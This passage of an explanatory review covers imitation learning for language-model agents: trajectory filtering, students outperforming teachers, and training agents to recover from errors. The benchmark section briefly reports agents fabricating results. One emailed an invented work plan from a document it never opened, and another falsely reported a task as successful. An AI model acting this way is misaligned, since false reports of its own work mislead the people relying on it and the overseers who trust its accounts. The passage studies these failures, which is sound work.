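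The filter also shifts the data towards easy tasks, because failures are more common on hard ones. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports that removing failed command-line attempts hurt its students more than shrinking the dataset did, and suggests this shift as one reason. The filter favours shorter attempts too. In Together AI's collection, failed attempts took 18 to 28% more steps than successful ones, depending on the task source.

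### Rewards in the teacher's own training

Even without a filter, outcomes can influence the student indirectly if the teacher was trained with RL. Suppose a teacher has already learned through RL to use plan A 90% of the time. A student that copies all of the teacher's attempts, including failures, also uses plan A 90% of the time and succeeds on 56% of its own attempts. The model in the earlier example needed two rounds of filtering to get there.

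*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, documents a case of this. Its developers first trained one version with RL, then had it write out reasoning for a large set of questions. They kept answers that passed the same reward check used in the RL stage, along with other quality checks, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them. That copy had learned from the rewards before going through any RL itself. (A second RL stage followed.)

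Datasets for coding and command-line agents differ in which teacher they use and how they filter trajectories. Among those with less strict filters, *Tmax* (2026) and *ZGCM-1* (2026) keep failed trajectories, while *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model to judge behaviour, such as whether the agent changes its approach after an error.

| Dataset | Teacher | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
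| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attempts that pass the tests |
| *SWE-smith* | Mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attempts that pass the tests, about 40% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Attempts that pass the tests, 60% |
| Shen and colleagues, largest run | GLM-4.6 | Attempts of suitable length, whatever the overlap |
| *Tmax* | Qwen 3.6 27B | All attempts with readable tool calls, about half of them successful |
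| *ZGCM-1* | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 | Successes and labelled failures, 71% successful |
| *LiteCoder-Terminal* | MiniMax M2 and M2.1 | Attempts whose behaviour the judge accepts |

The developers of the Claude, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use RL, including on tasks where a program checks the result, so outcome rewards have probably shaped most of the recent teachers in the table. It is harder to tell how much they contributed to a particular teacher, because its skill at fifty-step tasks also comes from pretraining and imitation. For an older teacher such as GPT-4o, RL may have relied mostly on people's ratings of single answers, which would teach it little about long tasks.

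The influence of reward can also pass through several models. Lauffer and colleagues used a larger open model as the expert for their 7-billion-parameter student, and that expert had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful attempts. Anything Claude had learned from rewards could therefore reach the student after two stages of copying.

### Degrees of outcome information

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training methods by where their data comes from and what reward weights it. Adding the teacher's history to that comparison gives a rough scale, with the most direct use of outcomes at the bottom:

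| What the student copies | How outcomes affect it |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations by people | Through what those people had learned from experience |
| All attempts by a teacher trained with RL | Through the teacher's earlier rewards |
| Only that teacher's successful attempts | Also through one selection by result |
| Its own successful attempts, once | Through its own results, as in a single round of RL |
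| Its own successful attempts, with new ones each round | Through its own results, again and again |

The order reflects how directly the student's training uses outcomes, not how much the student learns from them. A weak student may well learn more about what works from the unfiltered attempts of a teacher with extensive RL than from one round of filtering its own attempts. Most of the coding students trained by imitation belong in the middle row. At the bottom of the scale, as the rounds become shorter and more frequent, the main remaining difference from ordinary RL is that training discards failed attempts instead of teaching the student to avoid them.

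## Can an imitator outperform its demonstrators?

A student that copied its demonstrators perfectly would choose each action exactly as often as they do after the same history. It would then produce every trajectory as often as they do, and earn the same reward on average. If the demonstrations come in equal numbers from $k$ experts who all work on the same mix of tasks, the student's expected reward is

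$$J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i J(\pi_i).$$

The student's performance is an average of the experts' performances, so it can't exceed the best expert's and is usually worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this for single decisions in *Transcendence*. Their proof assumes the student has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so more demonstrations or a larger network wouldn't remove this limit.

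The argument assumes that the student samples its actions from the probabilities it has copied, that all the experts work on the same tasks, and that the student learns only from their actions. When one of these assumptions fails, the student can sometimes do better than every expert it learned from.

### Averaging out errors

When the student works alone, developers can adjust how it samples from its learned probabilities by setting a *temperature* $\tau$. The usual formula makes the chance of an action with learned probability $p$ proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. At temperature 1, the student copies the experts' frequencies. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance that it takes the action with the highest learned probability approaches 1.

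Suppose a chess position has five plausible moves. Each expert plays the right one 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other four:

| Temperature | Right move | Each wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A student that always takes the experts' most likely move avoids their errors, because no single wrong move is as common as the right one. This advantage grows with the length of the task. If a task needs ten such moves and one error ruins it, the experts succeed 0.6% of the time and the student succeeds every time.

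Zhang and colleagues prove that the student beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always taking the most likely action. Learning from a single expert who errs at random is enough for the student to do better. With several experts, the student in effect takes a vote among them, so the right action needs only a plurality.

The same vote makes the student repeat any mistake that most experts make. Suppose the experts fall into a trap in some position 60% of the time and find the right move the other 40%. A perfect copy of them avoids the trap in 40% of its games, but the low-temperature student falls into it every time. If one of the ten moves in the task above is a trap of this kind, the experts still succeed 0.4% of the time and the student never does. The student can also repeat a mistake that only a minority of experts make,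 if the others split between different correct answers. For example, if 30% of experts fix a bug one way, 30% fix it another way, and 40% make the same faulty edit, the student makes the faulty edit.

A student that learns from a language model gains less from this than one that learns from people, because the developer could also lower the teacher's temperature. The student may beat the teacher at the temperature used to record the data, but not at the teacher's best temperature.

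### A test with amateur chess games

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games from 2023 on Lichess, an online chess site. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue the text of a game one character at a time. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and never showed it a board or the rules. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it couldn't write a legal move in five attempts.

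The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. They outperformed their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning after each move by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way. Lowering the temperature also raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. That is still far from the perfect play in the example above, so the amateurs must have shared many of their errors.

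The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data from stronger players. But this evidence comes from three datasets, and they could measure variety only in positions that many games share, which are mostly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that a network this small, which has to keep track of the board from text, can't play much better than 1500 whoever it learns from.

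They also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

### Combining what different experts know

Voting helps more when the experts know different things. Suppose three people maintain a library. Each of them always finds the right edit in their own module and guesses among five possible edits in the other two, so each is right 47% of the time. Averaged across the three maintainers, the right edit in any module has a probability of 47% and each wrong one has 13%. A student that always makes the most likely edit is right in all three modules. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The result depends on the other maintainers guessing at random, because two people with the same misconception would outvote the one who knows the right edit.

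People also tend to work on what they know, which can allow a student to outperform its demonstrators even when it samples at temperature 1. Suppose one developer fixes 90% of parser bugs and 30% of display bugs, and another does the reverse. Each fixes 60% of an even mix. If each records demonstrations only in their stronger area, a student that imitates them perfectly fixes 90% of both kinds. This is probably part of why a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has broader knowledge than any one of them.

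With a single teacher, a student can still combine what the teacher found out on different occasions. Shen and colleagues had the model GLM-4.5-Air generate trajectories in one code repository at a time, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 8,000 of them. They compared student and teacher on the issues in SWE-bench Verified that come from the same repository:

| | Django | SymPy | Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
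| Student, 32,000-token window | 52.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| Teacher, 32,000-token window | 51.2% | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| Student, 64,000-token window | 56.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Teacher, 64,000-token window | 58.6% | 56.0% | 48.9% |

With the shorter window, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher on two of the three repositories. Shen and colleagues explain that the student's weights contain knowledge of the repository that the teacher has to read into its context window. The student learned from thousands of the teacher's attempts, each of which the teacher began with no memory of the others.

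The evidence that the student outperformed its teacher is weak, though. Shen and colleagues have low confidence even that the student matched its teacher, because the difference is within the noise of three training runs. With the longer window, the teacher scored higher on every repository, which they attribute to training the student only on text of up to 32,000 tokens. The student's scores with the shorter window are also the best from three ways of filtering the data for each repository. Without the extra filters on long edits and long tool outputs, the student scored below its teacher on all three repositories.

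They are much more confident that specialised data beats general data. Even 16,000 general trajectories didn't bring the student up to its teacher's score on Django. The student had probably already seen these famous public repositories in pretraining, so the effect on a company's private code could be different.

### Learning from the teacher's evaluations

The ceiling argument also assumes that the student learns only which action the expert chose. A teacher that evaluates actions can provide much more information. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer played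 the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

The student learned from Stockfish and remained weaker than it. Against other programs on Lichess, the student was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713. Against people on Lichess, the student reached 2895 in blitz (fast games), which is grandmaster level and far above most of the people whose games supplied the positions. Ruoss and colleagues think the student's two ratings differ partly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and partly because people and programs rarely play each other, so the ratings aren't comparable. The student's 2895 against people therefore doesn't mean that it surpassed Stockfish, whose 2713 came from games against programs.

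They also compared this training with behaviour cloning. They trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, on three kinds of target, and then had them play one another. The last two columns give ratings relative to the cloned network:

| What the network learned to predict | Picks Stockfish's best move | Solves puzzles | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
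| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move (behaviour cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many move values as best moves. These extra examples account for roughly half of the 492-point advantage. With equal numbers of examples, the lead was still 252 points, enough to score about 81% against the cloned network.

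One reason for the remaining gap may be that a best-move label, like the accuracy figures in Go, treats all other moves alike. Suppose the best move gives a 62% chance of winning, the second-best gives 61%, and a third loses the queen and leaves 5%. Behaviour cloning penalises the student equally for preferring either of the other two. A student that predicts each move's chance of winning learns that the second-best move is nearly as good as the best and that the third is far worse.

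A student trained on value targets still learns from one position at a time, but it predicts Stockfish's estimate of how the whole game will end, which Stockfish obtained by looking ahead. The target therefore already reflects the consequences of a move, so it isn't myopic in the sense used for behaviour cloning. The labels in the robots' practice data carried similar information.

### What a demonstration leaves out

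A student can also fall below the ceiling because the record leaves out part of the expert's skill. The most obvious example is reasoning, and students trained without it did much worse in the coding and computer-use experiments described earlier. The choice of teacher can matter for the same reason. Shen and colleagues describe GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about equally good at fixing issues. Yet a student trained on just under 5,000 GLM trajectories resolved 38.5% of issues, while one trained on a similar number from Claude resolved 30.0%. They attribute this partly to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, which makes those models harder to copy.

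The expert may also know something that the student can't see. Suppose a colleague tells a developer which of two modules contains each bug, so she always opens the right one, but the recordings leave out these conversations. At best, the student learns that developers open each module half of the time, so it starts in the wrong one in half of its attempts. It may then stay there, treating its own guess as if it were informed, because in every demonstration the developer opened the module with the bug.

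A related problem, *causal confusion*, arises when the student relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but didn't cause it. In a standard example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on while the car is braking. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the light predicts it very well in the recording. A student that relies on the light has a low training loss, but it doesn't start to brake when it drives alone, because the light is still off. Recording more information can therefore make the student worse.

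The chess transformer shows a simpler effect of missing information. Ruoss and colleagues gave it only the current position, not the moves before it. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, which the network couldn't detect. It also couldn't remember a winning plan from one move to the next, and sometimes switched between several until it could no longer win. To reduce these problems, Ruoss and colleagues added rules to the surrounding program. When the network's five best moves all seemed almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed, the program let Stockfish choose among them.

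### Learning over months

Human experts also improve while they work. A developer who joins a project knows far more about it after a year, whereas a student's weights usually stay fixed after training. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that imitation can't transfer this ability to keep learning.

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a transformer trained to imitate another network as it learns an Atari game by RL, from random play through a million updates. The transformer's weights are fixed after training, so to imitate the learning and not just a snapshot of the learner, it would have to reproduce in its activations what the RL algorithm does by changing the other network's weights a million times. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, since it could consider every possible program, including the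 learning algorithm itself. Training a transformer, however, can only produce the transformer that comes closest. By the same reasoning, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data.

One commenter objected that a language model can write notes and read them later, so the results of one long computation can feed into the next, and that RL could teach a model to write notes it can use well. Byrnes replied that the same fixed weights have to make sense of the notes each time. As a test, he proposed training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them, but acknowledges that nobody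 has done the experiment.

Cole Wyeth, who has proposed an approach to AI safety based on imitating people, disagrees with part of this. He accepts that learning within the context window is probably not enough, but he sees no reason in principle why imitation couldn't train a system that also updates its weights as it works. The system would still be trained to match what the person does, including how the person changes over time, and it would learn to make whatever updates that requires. He concedes that the developer would already need to have a strong algorithm for continual learning.

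After this concession, the two disagree less than they first seem to. Byrnes's claim is about a model with fixed weights, and he agrees that imitation could in principle select the right learning algorithm from a family already written down. Both also said that a transformer shown the chess program AlphaZero improving to a rating of 2500 could not continue the improvement to 3500 without changing its weights. Wyeth thinks a future imitation learner could do it if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed. Byrnes thinks this kind of improvement requires an objective other than imitation, but neither has experimental evidence.

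*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither claimed that the solution would come from imitation. Byrnes doesn't think the limit matters much for tasks that take a person about eight hours, because a model trained on billions of lines of code can do them mostly by recombining what it has already learned. If he is right, we can learn little about this limit from benchmarks made of such tasks.

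### When there is no stronger teacher

Most of the coding students in earlier sections are well below the ceiling. Four comparisons from 2026 measure student and teacher on the same test:

| Teacher | Test | Student | Teacher's own score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 46.6% | 50.5% | 3.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.5% | 60.8% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.2% | 69.6% | 7.4 |
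| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | PaperBench | 55.9 | 69.8 | 13.9 |

The first two rows come from Shen and colleagues, who trained both students from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. GLM-4.6 scored 10.3 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, but its student scored only 2.9 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air's student. The two teachers were about equally useful when there were few trajectories. The stronger teacher became more useful only when the weaker one's student stopped improving, a few points below its teacher. We would expect this pattern if a small student is limited first by its data and later by its teacher.

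A student can be too small to benefit much from a better teacher, so its size can matter more than the teacher's quality. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish, the teacher, ten times as long to evaluate each move, their 9-million-parameter network solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% before.

A company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. Shen and colleagues say that a teacher's performance largely limits its student's, that the gains beyond it are modest, and that further progress at the frontier may therefore require RL. They also fitted a curve to the scores of GLM-4.5-Air's students, and it levels off at about 70%, almost 20 points above the teacher. They call this extrapolation uncertain, and their claim that the teacher limits the student is a good reason to distrust it.

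Chess gives an idea of how far other methods can surpass the best imitator. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they aren't directly comparable with the transformer's 2895. But in a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran with all programs in the same pool, an earlier Leela with search was rated 2858, the 50-millisecond Stockfish 2711 and the imitating transformer 2299.

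A company with a frontier model still has some ways to train an imitator that outperforms its demonstrators. It can collect demonstrations from people who are better than its model at particular things, and combine them. It can let the model search or reason for longer and then train it to reach the same answer faster, as AlphaGo Zero did with its own search. It can also filter the model's own attempts by their results, which adds information that no demonstrator supplied. Averaging out errors helps less, because the company can already run its own model at a low temperature.

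## Can demonstrations teach an agent to recover from its mistakes?

An expert who seldom makes mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, gives a student trained by behaviour cloning few examples of how to recover from them. Yet, as the earlier arithmetic showed, recovery largely determines how fast errors add up over a long task.

Language-model teachers make mistakes, so their demonstrations include some repairs. In Tao and colleagues' work, for example, the student learned from the steps that followed its teacher's errors. But if developers keep only successful runs, most of the mistakes left are ones the teacher could easily fix, and a weaker student makes different mistakes. Developers who want more examples of repairs have to create mistakes or collect them.

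### How driving and robotics research created mistakes

Dean Pomerleau met this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. The human driver stayed in the middle of the road, so the training images never showed the road from anywhere else. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, with learning switched off during the swerve and on again during the return, but this would have required a lot of swerving, which is dangerous in traffic. Instead, his software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, which showed the road as if the van were too far to one side or pointing the wrong way. The software then used simple geometry to calculate the steering direction that would bring the van back.

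In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of the self-driving company Waymo applied a similar idea to whole stretches of driving. They trained their network, ChauffeurNet, on about 30 million examples, but found that plain imitation wasn't enough for complex situations. So they took recorded trajectories, moved the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre, and fitted a smooth path through the new point that rejoined the original one. The network could learn how to return to the lane from the second half of such a path. To keep it from also learning to drift out of the lane, they gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so the finished system didn't learn from imitation alone.

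DART, a method that Michael Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, creates mistakes while the expert is demonstrating. The system adds random noise to the expert's commands, which pushes the robot slightly off course, so the expert has to correct for it. The recording keeps the expert's intended command, without the noise. Laskey and colleagues set the amount of noise to match the errors of a trained student, so that the expert visits roughly the situations the student will reach. When a robot had to grasp objects in a cluttered space, DART did 62% better on average than ordinary behaviour cloning. This result fits the later proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that noisy demonstrations can prevent exponential error growth.

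All three methods need some way to get the right action in the altered situation. On a road, it can be computed from geometry or a smooth curve, and in DART the expert is still in control and supplies it. But no formula gives the right next command for a half-broken software project, so a person or a model has to find it.

### Keeping the mistake but not learning it

The usual recipe for language-model agents starts from a history that contains a wrong step. In the date-parser task, the agent opens `cli.py` and the output shows only command-line options. The developer then appends a correction, perhaps a thought that the parser must be elsewhere and a command to open `dates.py`. If the wrong action $\tilde a_k$ at step $k$ produced the observation $\tilde o_k$, the loss is

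$$L_{\text{rec}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_{k+1} = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, \tilde a_k, \tilde o_k).$$

The sum starts after the mistake, so the student reads the wrong step, as it reads tool outputs, but training does not make that step more likely. If the sum included step $k$ and a fifth of the training runs began with this detour, a perfect imitator would open `cli.py` first in a fifth of its own runs. Masking the mistake serves the same purpose as switching off ALVINN's learning during a swerve.

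### Mistakes that developers insert

The simplest way to get wrong steps is to insert them into successful trajectories. *GUI-Reflection*, a 2025 dataset of 8,640 trajectories on mobile phones, does this, following each error immediately with a reflection and a fix. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified 71.2% of the errors in a sample as execution errors, such as a click in the wrong place. The trajectories average 3.8 steps, so a student sees only mistakes that become visible right away.

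In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) instead inserted tool failures: timeouts, error messages and malformed outputs. They cut existing tool-use trajectories at the failure and had GPT-5 write the recovery, which gave them more than 50,000 examples. The training loss covers the whole trajectory and counts the recovery tokens twice. When the trained agent hits an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the remedy recorded for it.

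The share of failures from which the agents recovered shows how much came from training and how much from the bank:

| Model | Before training | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without the bank | PALADIN with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

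Three of the models did much better when trained on recoveries than on successes. For Llama it made no difference until the agent could use the bank. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly measure how closely an agent's recoveries match the kind GPT-5 writes and scores highly. These failures are also the easiest kind to notice, because the tool returns an error, and they usually do no damage.

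A third approach adds an already corrected mistake to the history. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses this as one part of a larger method. At each step of an expert trajectory, the current student proposes four actions, and training raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the student's most likely wrong action. The student never carries out its proposals, so the method needs no live tools. On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 41.4% of the time after this training and 21.7% after plain imitation.

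In the recovery variant, the history contains an earlier wrong action and its correction, and the target is still the expert's current action. Training a 2-billion-parameter model without this variant lowered its accuracy on a tool-use test from 90.9% to 89.2%, and from 85.5% to 78.5% when Chen and Yuille changed how the tasks were presented, for example by renaming tools. The variant made the model more robust, but neither test measured recovery. Since the history already includes the correction, the student mainly learns to keep acting correctly after a mistake has been fixed. That could reduce self-conditioning, the tendency to err more after earlier errors, but Chen and Yuille didn't test this. They acknowledge that their method covers only situations from expert trajectories and can't discover those the student reaches in its own long runs.

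### Learning from the agent's own failed runs

Two projects from October 2026 start with real failures. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt command-line tasks and saved a snapshot of the machine at the end of each failed run. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that snapshot. The researchers told it that the attempt had failed but didn't show it the hidden tests, so it had to work out what was wrong from the files and the command history. They instructed it to inspect what the failed attempt had left behind, go back to the original task, test the old approach independently, and discard anything built on a wrong assumption.

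Xie and colleagues kept continuations that passed the tests, unless they violated the task's constraints or repeated a failing command without a real change. That left about 10,000 recoveries. The researchers fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model on 6,000 of them, computing the loss only on the teacher's tokens. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 25.8%, a gain of five of the 89 tasks. With so few tasks, the gain could be partly luck, and the researchers report no comparison with fine-tuning on an equal amount of successful work.

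The training examples also begin with a statement that the student's previous attempt failed. This teaches the student to diagnose and repair a known failure, but not to notice one without being told, as it would have to during an ordinary run.

### What happens when nobody announces the error

Hu and colleagues built a test without the warning, for agents that operate a desktop through the screen and, in most cases, the command line. They used MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications for purposes such as banking, email and shopping. They chained its tasks into longer workflows, so that one task's result becomes another's input, and computed the correct value at every stage in advance. When an agent failed, they could compare its run with these values to find the *root cause*, the first uncorrected action that made the task fail.

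The benchmark contains 619 failed runs by six agents. Wrong plans and misread situations account for 57.3% of the root causes, while execution errors such as misplaced clicks account for only 19.1%. The rest are mostly runs that stopped too early or used up their steps. In one case, an agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies. In another, GPT 5.5 was supposed to summarise a project document but never opened it, and emailed a colleague an invented work plan and deadline.

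The first clear sign of such an error came a median of 17 steps after its root cause, and in 60% of the cases where a sign appeared, it came only at the last step. In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 was asked to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and wrongly reported success at step 43. A dataset in which every error is fixed on the next step has no examples of errors that stay hidden this long.

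To test recovery, Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue. They first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. This gave 2,250 starting states, and the agents could take up to 100 more steps from each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing inherited errors, 44.0%, when it took over five steps after the root cause. Every other agent stayed below 33% at every takeover point. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate of complete recovery, 25.5%, counting a success in any of three runs.

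How well an agent completed tasks did not predict how well it noticed errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of MyPCBench's tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its own inherited errors, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to strong agents, because each agent faced only its own failures and strong agents fail mainly on hard tasks. Strong agents also contributed few of the 2,250 states (69 from GPT 5.5 and 139 from Claude), so their results at a single takeover point are noisy.

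Noticing an error helped only a little. On average across the agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% when it hadn't. (These single-run rates are too high to be consistent with the any-of-three rates above, so the two probably rest on different checks.) Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. A judge model looked for doubts about the earlier work only in the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, so an agent that discovered the problem later was counted as not noticing it.

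### Training on verified recoveries

The training set uses separate workflows. From each broken state, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to finish the task with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that contradicted that step, and a third also listed the affected data. If all of these attempts failed, a stronger teacher tried once. Hu and colleagues kept the first continuation that passed an automatic check. They then removed the hints from the training text, much as Zelikman and colleagues had done, so the student had to learn to find the error without being told where it was.

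This produced 8,577 verified recoveries with an average of 60 steps. For comparison, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. In the table, the first two columns of results are averages over takeovers of the untrained model's own failures, and the last three count a success in any of three runs:

| Fine-tuned on | Notices the inherited error | Completes the task after the error | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
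|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Verified recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries made the model much better at noticing errors than training on successful runs did. It also helped more on tasks the model started from scratch, including those in Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment. One possible reason is that a model starting from scratch soon makes its own mistakes and has to deal with them. Another is that the recoveries come from cases some agent had failed, which may be harder and more instructive than the successful runs, even though the workflows were the same.

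The trained model scored 16.1% on the graded checklist of individual requirements, up from 5.0% before training, but it still finished fewer than one in fifty tasks. It finished none when it took control 20 or more steps after the root cause. The agents kept only the latest 20 screenshots, so by 25 steps they could no longer see the mistake. Some failures, like the trophy order or the email, also can't be undone, so full success may have been impossible from some of the states.

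The same model did better with failures from stronger agents. When it took over from Kimi-K3 immediately after the root cause of the failure, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 itself completed 11.6%. When it took over 20 steps after the root cause, it completed 15.2%, while Kimi-K3 completed 23.1%. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model a general habit of checking recent work, which helps less once an error has spread through several applications.

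### Why learned corrections may not transfer

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that fine-tuning could teach correction at all. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems. Between the attempts, the model received only an instruction to correct any error there might be, with no sign of whether its answer was right. They tried two kinds of supervised training. One used the model's own successful corrections, and the other paired its wrong answers with separate right answers to the same problem:

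| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

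The last two columns are shares of all problems. Training on corrections mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, while in the fourth row it raised accuracy by 1.8. Of that 13-point improvement, 12.2 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong answers. In the last row, the model had learned never to change its answer.

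Kumar and colleagues also tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts during training. It kept improving on a fixed set from the original model, even for problems outside the training data, but got much worse at correcting the first attempts it was now producing itself. The mistakes in the training data were the model's own when they were collected, but fine-tuning changed the model and therefore its mistakes. Training on an agent's own failures thus does not permanently solve covariate shift, because each round of training makes the collected failures less representative. With RL on fresh attempts, the model's second attempts scored about 4 points higher than its first.

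Unlike the model in this experiment, coding and desktop agents can check their work by running a test or reopening a document. Without such evidence, it may often be best to leave an answer alone. This difference could explain why Hu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from supervised recoveries, although their results also show that the benefit is limited when the evidence is hard to find.

Supervised training has since worked better in mathematics too. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, took failed solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, cut each one off halfway, and had the model continue it five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and trained on those alone, leaving the first half out of the loss. With 6,000 examples, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on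 the same number of complete successes. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 45.3% with the continuations and 43.3% with the complete successes.

This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Chen and colleagues measured final accuracy, not how often the model corrected itself after a mistake. They also didn't check that the first half of each failed solution contained an error. Every recovery comes from a problem the model had failed at least once, while complete successes come more often from easy problems, so some of the advantage may come from practicing on harder problems.

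### Mistakes in pretraining data

Fine-tuning may come too late for some of these skills. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems with program-generated solutions. A typical mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the numbers it depends on are known. They inserted such mistakes into the solutions, each followed immediately by its correction, and compared the results with training on the same number of tokens without errors.

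Models trained on mistakes and corrections solved more problems. Within a reasonable range, adding more mistakes helped more, even when about half of the steps had one inserted before them. Ye and colleagues didn't need to mask the mistakes, because the models still wrote mostly correct steps. This is probably because the mistakes were random, so no particular wrong step became as probable as the right one. An agent's real mistakes are more systematic, so masking them is a sensible precaution.

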